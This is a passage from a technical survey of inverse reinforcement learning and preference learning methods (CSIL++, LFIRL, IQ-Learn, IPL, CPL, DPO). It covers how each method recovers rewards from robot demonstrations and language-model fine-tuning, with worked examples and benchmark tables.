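The largest gain was on threading, a precise insertion task, where the success rate rose from 14% to 92%. CSIL++ reached at least 90% on five of the six tasks and was the only method that never fell below pi-0.5's starting performance. CSIL++ made little progress on nut assembly, where ten times as many demonstrations helped more than practice. ResFit did better than CSIL++ on mug cleanup and coffee, but its results on threading varied widely, with a regret of 0.50 at the lower quartile and 4.93 at the upper.

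XQC is the most useful comparison because it shares CSIL++'s small policy, initial cloning and starting data. But it lacks both the coherent reward and the penalty for departing from the cloned policy, so we can't tell how much each contributed to CSIL++'s results. The penalty may matter a lot, because Scherer and colleagues mention a concurrent method, DICE-RL, that also avoids the initial drop in performance by regularizing the policy, without a coherent reward.

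CSIL++ also uses task feedback. The simulator signals when the robot succeeds and then ends the episode. The coherent reward is always negative in these tasks, so ending the episode avoids further penalties, and the success signal acts as a reward.

On a real robot arm, CSIL++ learned to push a cube along a track with near-perfect success after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes. Training pi-0.5 on 50,000 additional steps of expert demonstrations brought it to about 50% success. The experiment covered a single task, with 25 trials per evaluation. Scherer and colleagues caution that the method needs a reasonable cloned policy to start from, and that it reinforces whatever the demonstrators did, including hesitation.

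### Recovering Q from the slope of a policy

Chen and colleagues use Q-score matching to recover a reward from a diffusion policy. Such a policy generates an action by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. To guide each step, its network estimates the score, ∇_a log π(a|s), which is the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its probability fastest.

For a soft-optimal policy, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). V doesn't depend on the action, so

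∇_a log π(a|s) = ∇_a Q(s,a).

The score therefore gives the slope of Q at each action. The method, LFIRL, recovers the remaining quantities one after another:

1. Train a Q-network whose slope matches the score. An added loss keeps the expert's action slightly above nearby actions.
2. Estimate V from Q with the same exponential loss as XQL, which avoids summing over continuous actions.
3. Find an offset b(s) to add to Q in each state.
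4. Estimate V again from the corrected Q-function.
5. Train a reward network to predict Q(s,a) − γV(s').

Adding an offset b(s) to every Q-value in a state changes neither the slopes nor the policy, so the method has to choose b(s) separately. Chen and colleagues choose the offset that makes the squared implied reward small. They also penalize b(s)² and require a value of zero in absorbing states. This selects one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations, by a criterion much like IQ-Learn's χ² penalty.

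The first step is also approximate, because the network learns the score of noisy actions, which approaches the policy's own score only as the noise disappears. Suppose the expert's actions in a state are normally distributed with a variance of 0.01. The slope of the score is then −100, but mixing the actions half and half with standard normal noise changes it to about −2. LFIRL fits one Q-function to the slopes at every noise level, so the result is likely to be too flat around the expert's action.

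Chen and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with the true ones on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a block-pushing task and a robot hand that turns a pen. LFIRL's correlation averaged 0.77 over the six tasks, ranging from 0.67 in the kitchen to 0.84 in the largest maze. The next-best method averaged 0.69, and IQ-Learn averaged 0.53, compared with the 0.99 that Garg and colleagues had reported for the hopper. LFIRL's rank correlation, which ignores the scale of the rewards, averaged 0.85. Leaving out the offset lowered performance in every task where they tested this change. The criterion for choosing the offset therefore suited these tasks, although the demonstrations could not have shown this.

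LFIRL took 0.4 to 1.9 hours per task, including training the diffusion policy. The fastest alternative took 1.4 to 3.8 hours, and IQ-Learn took 7 to 15. But LFIRL outputs a reward, so improving on the cloned policy requires a separate reinforcement learning run. In addition to the demonstrations, the method uses transitions that a reference policy collected beforehand. Its results got worse with fewer demonstrations.

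### Text generation as a decision process

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, and the episode ends when the model produces an end token.

The dynamics are known and deterministic. The expectation over next states disappears from the implied reward, leaving

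r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s'), with s' = the text s followed by the token a.

Random next states therefore can't bias the squared reward, as they can in robotics.

A language model has the form of a soft Q-function. For each possible next token it outputs a number, called a logit, and the token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If we read the logits as Q-values, these probabilities are the soft-optimal policy exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) is the log of that sum. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both maximize the likelihood of recorded text, so they are forms of behavioral cloning.

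### IQ-Learn for language models

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt IQ-Learn to fine-tuning. With the χ² penalty, the loss is

E_ρE[−log π(a|s) + λ(V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s'))²].

The first term is the usual likelihood loss. The squared expression is the implied reward, because V(s) + log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a). When λ = 0, the method is ordinary fine-tuning. The loss is IQ-Learn's offline loss in different notation, so it needs only recorded text.

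In principle the penalty should change little, for the same reason as with a deterministic expert. Most texts in a dataset soon diverge from all the others, and after that each recorded state has only one next token. Any gain must therefore come mostly from how the network generalizes between texts.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model on summarization, school mathematics and translation. Compared with likelihood training, IQ-Learn gave small improvements in task performance and larger ones in the variety of the generated text. On small subsets of a news summarization dataset, likelihood training overfit and got worse over time, while IQ-Learn did not.

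The most detailed figures are for English-to-German translation with PaLM 2. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

| λ | Validation BLEU | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (likelihood only) | 26.9 | 32.3 |
| 0.05 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| 0.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 33.7 |

Even a small penalty brought most of the improvement, and a twentyfold increase in λ made little further difference. A general regularizing effect could explain this pattern as well as the model having learned to plan ahead could. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested an entropy bonus as an alternative regularizer on the T5 models, and it neither prevented overfitting nor preserved performance as well. They did not compare IQ-Learn with weight decay, which had closed most of the gap between cloning and ValueDICE on the walking robots.

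The extra computation is modest. An update took 4% longer than likelihood training for the smallest T5 model and 31% longer for the largest. Generating text during training, as an online method must, would have more than doubled the time.

Online training added variety but hardly improved accuracy in mathematics. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model cannot take back a token, so once it writes a wrong word, its text can no longer match one the expert wrote. In a small artificial environment, online IQ-Learn had a success rate more than 11% higher than the offline version when the learner could undo mistakes, and the difference was much smaller when it could not. SequenceMatch, an earlier adaptation of IQ-Learn to text, gives the model an extra token that deletes the previous one.

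The end token exposes GAIL to the same termination and survival biases that affect it in walking robots. Depending on the sign of the rewards, the model can learn to end the text immediately or to write until it reaches the length limit. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start GAIL from a model already fine-tuned by likelihood, and found it very hard to stabilize with PaLM 2.

### Do the implied rewards measure quality?

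Wulfmeier and colleagues also summed the implied rewards over texts the model had generated and compared the totals with standard quality measures. For this test they used the online version, which mixes the model's own texts into the penalty. The table shows the rank correlations. ROUGE measures a summary's overlap with a reference summary.

| Task | Measure | IQ-Learn | Likelihood only |
|---|---|---|---|
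| Summarizing posts | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Summarizing posts | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The high correlations are with measures of similarity to human reference texts, as one would expect, since online IQ-Learn learns to assign higher rewards to human texts than to the model's own. The correlation was weak in mathematics, where a fluent solution can have the wrong answer. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that only the final number counts toward the score, so most of the rewards along the way have no bearing on it.

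The near-zero correlations for likelihood training seem to conflict with the claim by Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model. They call this the endogenous reward, prove that it is equivalent to a reward learned by offline inverse reinforcement learning, and extract it without further training. In their experiments, it outperformed methods that prompt a language model to act as a judge, and could also outperform explicitly trained reward models.

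The equivalence fits the earlier result that IQ-Learn without a penalty is likelihood training. But without a penalty, the logits determine Q only up to a function of the state. Wulfmeier and colleagues, who start IQ-Learn from a pretrained model, acknowledge that the logits show how much better one token is than another, but that the values V(s) can be arbitrarily wrong.

For example, suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the logits for "Paris" and "Lyon" are 2 and 0. After either word the model always ends its answer. With γ = 1 and a value of zero after the end token, the rewards depend on the level of the logits in the states after each word:

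| Value after "Paris" | Value after "Lyon" | Reward for "Paris" | Reward for "Lyon" | Total for "Paris" | Total for "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | −1 | −5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | −1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The two rows describe the same model, which answers "Paris" 88% of the time. In one row "Paris" has the higher immediate reward, and in the other "Lyon" does. Only the total rewards agree, because the reward for the end token cancels the arbitrary value. Rewards for single tokens are therefore the least reliable, though they would be the most useful for finding where an answer goes wrong.

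For a complete answer, the sum telescopes to

Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(s₀) + log π(answer | prompt).

The term V(s₀) is the same for every answer to one prompt, so the total ranks those answers by their likelihood. The total can't be used to compare answers to different prompts, because V(s₀) is arbitrary. This may explain some of the near-zero correlations, since Wulfmeier and colleagues calculated them over whole validation sets, with a different prompt for each text. Ranking answers within each prompt could have given a better result, so their test doesn't refute Li and colleagues' claim.

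Likelihood is still an imperfect measure of quality, because adding tokens can only lower it. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token scores −6.9, while a hundred-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token scores −10.5. Dividing by length would change the ranking, but the result would no longer be the total reward described in the theory.

Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward produces a policy with a better error bound than the original model. As with CSIL, the improvement can't come from the reward alone, because at an entropy weight of 1 the original model is already the soft-optimal policy for its own reward. Lowering the weight to β makes the probability of each complete answer proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/β. If a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, training with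 β = 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31.

Training of this kind makes likely answers more likely. It helps when the model's most probable answer is better than its average one, as it often is for factual questions, and hurts when the model is confidently wrong. The inverse reinforcement learning view assumes that likelihood reflects an expert's aims. This is reasonable for demonstrations people wrote to show how to do a task. But pretraining text comes from many writers with different aims, so a high likelihood there may only mean that a phrase is common.

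## Learning from preferences without a reward model

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Picking the better of two attempts is often easier, and preference-based reinforcement learning infers what people want from such choices. Most methods first train a separate reward model. Inverse preference learning (IPL), from Hejna and Sadigh, skips that step by applying the inverse Bellman operator to preferences instead of demonstrations.

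### The two-stage method

Each comparison involves two segments, which are short recordings of states and actions. The Bradley–Terry model, which SPRINQL also uses, assumes that the rater adds up an unobserved reward over each segment and tends to pick the higher total. If R(σ) = Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) is the total for segment σ, the probability that the rater prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂)).

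Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

The first stage trains a network r(s,a) to maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices. The second stage runs reinforcement learning on that reward, often offline, with a larger dataset of unrated transitions. Errors in the reward model carry over to the Q-function and then to the policy. The designer also has to decide when to stop training the reward model, which normally takes extra comparisons. In tests by Hejna and Sadigh, stopping too early or too late made the final policy worse.

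### Putting a Q-function in place of the reward

IPL replaces each reward in the Bradley–Terry model with the implied reward of a Q-function, so the total for a segment becomes

R_Q(σ) = Σ_t [Q(s_t,a_t) − γV(s_{t+1})].

The gradient of the preference loss then flows directly into Q. The method minimizes

−E[log P_Q(preferred ≻ rejected)] + λE[(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))²],

where λ sets the strength of a reward regularizer. Both terms use the recorded next state, so random transitions bias them much as they do in IQ-Learn.

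V has to belong to a good policy. Suppose a robot can take a prize worth 1 or enter a room that contains a prize worth 10, and γ is 0.9. If V comes from a policy that ignores the prize in the room, entering has a Q-value of 0 and the small prize has a Q-value of 1. These Q-values imply the correct rewards and explain every comparison, but a robot that follows them takes the small prize. With V from the optimal policy, entering has a Q-value of 9. IPL therefore alternates between fitting Q to the comparisons and improving V.

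Offline, V must not depend on actions that the data lack. Hejna and Sadigh derive IPL with the exponential loss from XQL, whose minimum is

V(s) = α log E_μ[exp(Q(s,a)/α)],

where μ is the policy that produced the data. Their main experiments use IQL's loss instead, a squared error with a weight of 0.7 where Q is above V and 0.3 where it is below. If the data contain two actions equally often, with Q-values of 1 and 0, IQL's estimate is 0.70. XQL's is 0.56 at α = 2, the setting for the walking robots, and approaches 1 as α shrinks. So "optimal" here means optimal for a learner that stays close to the data. The policy comes from cloning the recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with Q(s,a) − V(s).

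The regularizer is necessary because comparisons don't determine the level of the reward. Adding a constant to every reward shifts every Q-value but changes no preference between segments of equal length. As V improves during training, the implied rewards and Q-values can keep growing without affecting the preference loss. The regularizer prevents this by penalizing the squared reward. For a finite environment, Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward that minimizes the penalized loss. The proof requires a penalty on every state-action pair, while the practical version penalizes only recorded ones.

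### How IPL performed

The main benchmark uses people's choices between recordings of two walking robots and a robot arm. For the walking robots, replay data come from a policy still in training, and medium-expert data mix mediocre and expert behavior. For the arm, the data come from either one proficient operator or several operators of varying skill. The baseline learns an ordinary reward model, then applies IQL with the same settings as IPL. Preference Transformer replaces that reward model with a larger one that uses the segment's history. The table lists normalized scores after a million training steps, averaged over five seeds.

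| Task and data | Comparisons | IQL with true reward | Preference Transformer | Reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 500 | 83 | 85 | 70 | 74 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 74 | 69 | 103 | 75 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 73 | 71 | 69 | 60 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 108 | 110 | 109 | 109 |
| Lift, proficient | 100 | 97 | 92 | 99 | 98 |
| Lift, mixed | 500 | 87 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
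| Can, proficient | 100 | 75 | 70 | 76 | 75 |
| Can, mixed | 500 | 56 | 51 | 54 | 58 |
| Average | | 81 | 79 | 84 | 79 |

Hejna and Sadigh describe IPL as equal to or better than their reward model on six of the eight tasks, counting scores within 5% as equal. IPL's mean score is higher on only two. Published scores for the same kind of reward model average 68, while their version, which they tuned carefully and trained on random parts of each segment, averages 84. That improvement is larger than any gap between the methods in the table, so the benchmark supports the claim that IPL can work without a reward model, but not that removing the reward model improves performance.

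IPL's clearer advantages are size and consistency. It has about 279,000 parameters, compared with 348,000 for the reward-model baseline and 2.9 million for Preference Transformer. Its scores also varied less between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 8.2 and 9.1 for the other two. When IPL and the reward-model baseline each had about 14,000 parameters, IPL did better because the smaller reward model could not fit the comparisons.

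Without the regularizer, IPL's score fell from 74 to 10 on the hopper replay data and from 60 to 5 on the walker replay data. IPL's performance often peaked before training ended, which Hejna and Sadigh attribute to the implied reward and the policy changing at the same time.

They also varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 4,000 on five simulated manipulation tasks. A script judged each comparison by choosing the segment with the higher true reward. IPL had the higher mean in 11 of the 20 settings. On the button-pressing task, it trailed by 13 points with 500 comparisons and led by 12 with 4,000.

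### Telling shaped rewards apart

Comparisons can provide information about the reward that demonstrations lack. In the two-state example, the learner can stay in A or go to the absorbing state B, and potential shaping gives several rewards that all produce a 55% chance of going. Suppose a rater compares two three-step segments that start in A. In one, the learner goes at once and then spends two steps in B. In the other, it stays three times. If the rater adds up rewards without discounting, the four rewards predict different choices:

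| Reward for going | Reward for staying | Reward per step in B | Total, "go" segment | Total, "stay" segment | Chance of preferring "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 82% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 88% |

Repeated comparisons would therefore distinguish these rewards. However, shifting the Q-values in A and B by the same amount adds a constant to every reward, and comparisons of equal-length segments can't detect that constant.

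The result also depends on whether the rater discounts later rewards. If the rater used the learner's γ of 0.5, the totals in the second row would be 3 and 1.75, and the chance of preferring "go" would be 78%. The chance in the first row would still be 73%. Discounted shaping terms telescope, so only the values at the two ends of a segment remain, and discounting shrinks the last one more in longer segments.

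### Scoring segments by regret

The Bradley–Terry model with summed rewards may not describe how people judge behavior. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task with a reward only at the goal. If neither of two segments reaches the goal, their total rewards are equal, even if one moves toward the goal and the other away. Most people would prefer the segment that moves toward the goal.

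They instead assume that people compare regret, which measures how much worse each action is than optimal behavior. The negative of regret is the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q and V belong to the optimal policy for the rater's reward. In a deterministic environment, the advantages over T steps add up to

Σ_t γ^t A(s_t,a_t) = Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) − V(s₀) + γ^T V(s_T).

A segment therefore scores higher if it ends in a promising state and lower if it starts in one, which explains the preference for moving toward the goal.

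With an entropy weight of α, the soft-optimal policy satisfies A(s,a) = α log π(a|s). Contrastive preference learning (CPL) substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry model, so the score of a segment is

Σ_t γ^t α log π(a_t|s_t).

Training raises the score of preferred segments relative to rejected ones. It is supervised learning on a single network, with no reward model, value function or next states. Hejna and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons from a rater who follows the regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy for the rater's reward. They also prove that CPL always learns an optimal policy for some reward, but this guarantee is weak because every policy is soft-optimal when its own log-probabilities are used as the reward.

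With limited data, many policies fit the preferences equally well. Suppose a state has three actions and raters have compared only the first two, preferring each half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, even though the second mostly takes an action nobody has compared. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) therefore multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number below 1. With a multiplier of 0.5 and α = 1, the first policy has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43, so training favors the first, which takes only the actions raters compared.

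### When the assumption is wrong

Under the regret model, the four rewards in the two-state example become indistinguishable again. Their advantages are the same, and without discounting each gives an 86% chance of preferring "go". Comparisons can distinguish shaped rewards only to the extent that people judge by something other than regret.

If people judge by regret but the method assumes summed rewards, it will treat the advantage as the reward. Hejna and colleagues show that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the advantage is a shaped version of the true reward. Assuming regret when people judge by summed rewards can change the policy. For example, if a rater sums the original rewards and prefers "go" 73% of the time, an undiscounted version of CPL fitted to this comparison alone would choose "go" with probability 0.45 instead of 0.55. It attributes part of the preference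 to the number of times the other segment stays.

The main CPL experiments can't show which model fits people better, because Hejna and colleagues generated the labels from the regret of a trained expert. The experiments used six simulated manipulation tasks and recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. Given object positions and one comparison for every two segments, CPL did better than earlier methods on five tasks. Given camera images, it roughly matched training a reward model and then running IQL, and it led on four tasks when the labels ranked every pair of segments. On images, CPL used 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for the reward model and IQL.

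Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on the human comparisons for the hopper and walker that IPL had used. There were too few comparisons to train on directly, so they trained a separate model to predict choices between whole segments and used it to label more data. CPL scored 109 on the hopper's medium-expert data, compared with 89 for the reward-model baseline, but only 48 on the walker's replay data, compared with 72 for the baseline. They suggest that the walker labels don't follow the regret model because one person produced them with a planned set of rules. The hopper result is also less clear than it looks, because the same implementation of the baseline had scored 103 in the IPL experiments.

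*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, a later paper on learning safe policies from recorded data, also takes up the regret model.

The 2025 paper gives two reasons for starting from CPL: summed rewards have been criticized as a model of human choice, and the reinforcement learning stage is computationally difficult.

### DPO as learning a Q-function

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a version of this approach for language models. It fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred, without training a separate reward model. Its original derivation treats a whole answer as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss for the token-level decision process.

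The setting is CSIL's, with β as the penalty weight and a reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training, as the prior. With γ = 1 and a value of zero after the end token, the rewards for a complete answer y to a prompt x again telescope, and their total is

V(s₀) + β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Both answers start from the same prompt, so V(s₀) cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, leaving DPO's loss, which compares the two answers' log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward if the answers share a prompt and are complete. They also prove that the map between rewards and optimal Q-functions is one-to-one in this undiscounted setting.

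Under those two conditions, comparing two answers by summed rewards also gives the same result as comparing them by regret, because the two totals differ only by the values of the first and last states, which are the same for both answers. This is why Hejna and his co-authors could present DPO as a special case of both IPL and CPL.

| Method | What the rater adds up | Score of a segment | What the segments must share | What training produces |
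|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | rewards | Σ r(s,a) | nothing | reward model, then values and a policy |
| IPL | rewards | Σ [Q(s,a) − γV(s')] | nothing | Q, V and a policy |
| CPL | advantages | Σ γ^t α log π(a\|s) | nothing | policy |
| DPO | rewards or advantages | β log(π/π_ref) | prompt, and a finished answer | policy |

The drawback is that such comparisons can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping. DPO's score for a token is an advantage, so it reflects how the token changed the answer's prospects, which may differ from the reward the rater had in mind for that token. The scores can still help locate errors. Rafailov and colleagues changed a salary and a job title in a summary, and both mistakes stood out in the trained model's token scores. They present this as a qualitative observation from a few examples.

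Under the Q-function view, searching for a likely answer should also act like searching for a high-reward one. On a summarization task, keeping the five most likely partial answers at each step raised the model's win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15%. Keeping more partial answers made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate again, a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

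DPO often lowers the likelihood of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones, though it is meant to promote the preferred ones. The average of log(π/π_ref) over answers from the reference model equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the models differ. If the developers first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers, as is common, those answers must become less likely on average. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. With β = 0.1, log-ratios of 5 and −5 give a predicted preference of 73%, and so do −5 and −15.

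*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) uses Q-functions to score the steps of a reasoning problem. It defines a step's Q-value as the log-odds that the solution will reach the correct answer, and uses potential shaping to argue that this Q-function implicitly defines a reward. Defining Q through the probability of success also determines its level in each state, which DPO's comparisons do not determine.

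### Implicit and explicit reward models

A model trained with DPO can rank new answers by β log(π/π_ref), which makes it an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model instead adds a linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and training used three seeds. The table gives the share of unseen pairs that each kind ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

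| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, implicit models did better after training on chat, but neither kind did much better than guessing after training on mathematics.

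Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how the two scores depend on individual tokens. Suppose raters prefer "Yes" to "No", and training adjusts only the final layer. An implicit model has separate output weights for each token, so this comparison changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No", and the difference between the scores of "Sure" and "Nope" stays the same. An explicit model uses one set of weights for all answers, so raising the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure" if the network represents them similarly. The proof covers one-token answers and fixed representations, but the gap was even wider in an experiment without these restrictions. After training on answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, explicit models ranked paraphrases correctly every time and implicit models about 2% of the time. The implicit models did far worse than the 50% expected from chance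 because training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

Another possible explanation is that an implicit model must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route through every point of a network and back to the start. Implicit models recognized valid routes 99% of the time, slightly more often than explicit models, but never generated one. An implicit model can therefore learn to recognize good answers without learning to produce them.

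The same weakness may not affect IPL on robots. A Q-network for continuous actions usually takes the action as an input, so similar actions share weights, much as similar answers do in an explicit reward model. Razin and colleagues tested only language models, and the IPL benchmarks measured the policy's performance, not how well the implied reward ranked unfamiliar behavior.

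## Whether the implied rewards are meaningful and transferable

Any reward that explains the expert's behavior is good enough for copying it, but the choice of reward matters for learning what the expert was trying to achieve or for training a new learner after conditions change. IQ-Learn's implied rewards closely track the true ones in some of the environments where it learned them. They are much less reliable when an action's effect changes, and rewards computed with the usual formula can then only reproduce the old policy.

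### Correlations with the true reward

Garg and colleagues compared implied and true rewards in five environments. The correlation was 0.99 for the hopper and for pole balancing, 0.92 for the lunar lander, 0.86 for the half-cheetah and 0.67 for Pong. For the hopper, they trained on ten demonstrations and correlated total rewards per episode, not rewards per step. They don't specify whether the expert, the trained learner or a range of policies produced those episodes. The pole-balancing figure almost certainly uses totals too, because the true reward there is 1 at every step and correlation with a constant is undefined.

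An episode's total reward is easier to match than the reward at each step. In pole balancing, an implied reward of 0.5 per step, whatever the learner does, would give totals that have a correlation of 1 with the true totals, because both are proportional to the number of steps. The hopper's episodes end early when it falls, so their length probably explains part of its 0.99 correlation too. The half-cheetah's episodes rarely or never end early, so its correlation of 0.86 is arguably better evidence than the hopper's.

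Adding up rewards also hides potential-based shaping. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the shaping function f alternates between 10 and 0 on successive steps of the hopper's movement. The individual rewards then change by +10 and −9.9 in turn, but their total over 1,000 steps changes by only 50, compared with an expert return of about 3,500.

If the episodes come from the expert, or from a learner that behaves much like it, the correlation tests the reward only on that kind of behavior. For example, if a bonus of 100 for a somersault were added to the true reward, the altered and true rewards would still have a correlation of 1 on episodes without somersaults, but a learner trained on the altered reward would try to learn somersaults. Reinforcement learning searches for the behavior that earns the most reward, so it tends to find errors that near-expert data would not reveal.

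High correlations are not universal either. In Chen and colleagues' tests on six other tasks, IQ-Learn's average was 0.53.

The other favorable evidence does not establish that the rewards are correct or transferable. In a grid world, IQ-Learn recovered nearly the same rewards as classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This agreement shows that IQ-Learn solves the intended problem, but since the classical method has the same ambiguity, it does not show that either method found the true reward. In the test where a robot arm reached for a moving target, the online learner kept updating its Q-function while it practiced, and the arm's physics never changed. Garg and colleagues fairly describe the imitation as generalizing well to unseen goals, but they did not train a new learner on a finished reward in that test.

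### What the reward measures at the optimum

Recall that with the χ² penalty, the reward that maximizes IQ-Learn's objective for a given policy is

r(s,a) = 2α(1 − ρ(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a)).

The true reward is not in this formula and affects the result only through the expert's behavior. The implied reward is positive for pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner does, and negative for pairs that the expert visits less often.

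If the expert visits every state-action pair that the learner does, averaging r over the expert's visits gives 2α(Σρ_E − Σρ) = 0. The formula therefore also sets the expert's average implied reward to zero, whether the expert was doing well or badly by its own standards.

In the earlier example with one state and two actions, the expert picks the first action 90% of the time. With α = 1, the learner picks it 83% of the time, and the implied rewards are 0.16 and −1.42, a difference of 1.58. If the expert was soft-optimal, the true rewards must differ by log 9, or 2.20. As α increases, which weakens the penalty, the implied rewards approach 0.22 and −1.98, which differ by 2.20 and still average zero over the expert's choices.

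Other regularizers give different functions of the same ratio, as Garg and colleagues show. The table applies their formulas to three cases.

| Divergence | Implied reward | Learner visits half as often as expert | Equally often | Twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ², α = 1 | 2(1 − ρ/ρ_E) | 1.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Squared Hellinger | √(ρ_E/ρ) − 1 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log ½(1 + ρ_E/ρ) | 0.41 | 0 | −0.29 |
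| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | −1 − log(ρ/ρ_E) | −0.31 | −1 | −1.69 |
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | ρ_E/ρ | 2.00 | 1 | 0.50 |

The two Kullback–Leibler versions differ even in the sign of the reward they give for a perfect match, which would matter a great deal for a learner that can end its episodes early.

Only the entropy bonus keeps the χ² reward from shrinking to zero. At an entropy weight of 0.01, which is typical of the control experiments, the gap between the two rewards in the example falls from 1.58 to about 0.02. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so tiny rewards can still have a correlation near 1 with the true ones. When a learner does things the expert rarely does, the episode gets a low total implied reward and usually a low true return as well, which may explain much of the measured correlation.

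The same reasoning applies to ReCOIL, which has no entropy term. For a fixed policy, minimizing its objective over Q gives an implied reward of 2β(ρ_E − ρ)/(βρ_E + (1 − β)ρ_D), where ρ_D is the distribution of the extra dataset and β is the weight on the expert. This reward is zero once the learner matches the expert. ReCOIL's accurate estimates of how often a policy visits each state therefore show that its Q-function measures differences in visits well, but they are not evidence about what the expert wanted.

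When there are several states, the regularizer also determines which shaped reward IQ-Learn recovers. As α grows, IQ-Learn's policy approaches the expert's, and the penalty then selects the reward with the smallest average square over the expert's visits. In the two-state example, the learner can stay in A or go to the absorbing state B, with γ = 0.5 and a true reward of 1 for going and 0 for everything else. If the expert starts in A, it spends 35% of its discounted visits on going, 29% on staying and 35% in B. Minimizing the average square with these weights gives rewards of 0.15 for going, −0.35 for staying and 0.15 for each step in B. These rewards produce exactly the right behavior, but they include a penalty for staying and a small reward for being in B, neither of which is in the true reward.

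Kang describes this selection as a preference built into the penalty, not as statistical identification of the true reward. More demonstrations make the selected reward more precise but do not move it toward the true one.

### When an action has a new effect

We can test transfer by changing the example so that going leaves the learner in A instead of leading to B. Both actions then lead to the same state, so the policy of a new learner trained with the same discount and entropy weight depends only on the difference between the two actions' rewards.

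| Reward given to the new learner | Going | Staying | Chance of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Shaped with f(A) = 2 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Shaped with f(A) = −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 62% |
| Shaped with f(B) = 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Chosen by a weak χ² penalty | 0.15 | −0.35 | 62% |
| Q(s,a) − γV(s'), computed on the new transitions | 0.20 | 0 | 55% |

In the original environment, all of these rewards led the learner to go 55% of the time. They separate now because a shaped state-action reward contains the term −γE[f(s')], calculated with the old dynamics. After the change, this term no longer cancels. Compared with the true reward, the learner in effect receives an extra

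γ(E_new[f(s')] − E_old[f(s')])

for each action. With f(A) = 2, going earns an extra 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1, which doubles its advantage over staying. The error is zero for any action whose effects have not changed, and for all actions if f is constant.

The last row differs in that it gives back the old policy. It uses the single-transition reward that Garg and colleagues recommend, with s' taken from the changed environment. This result is not specific to the example.

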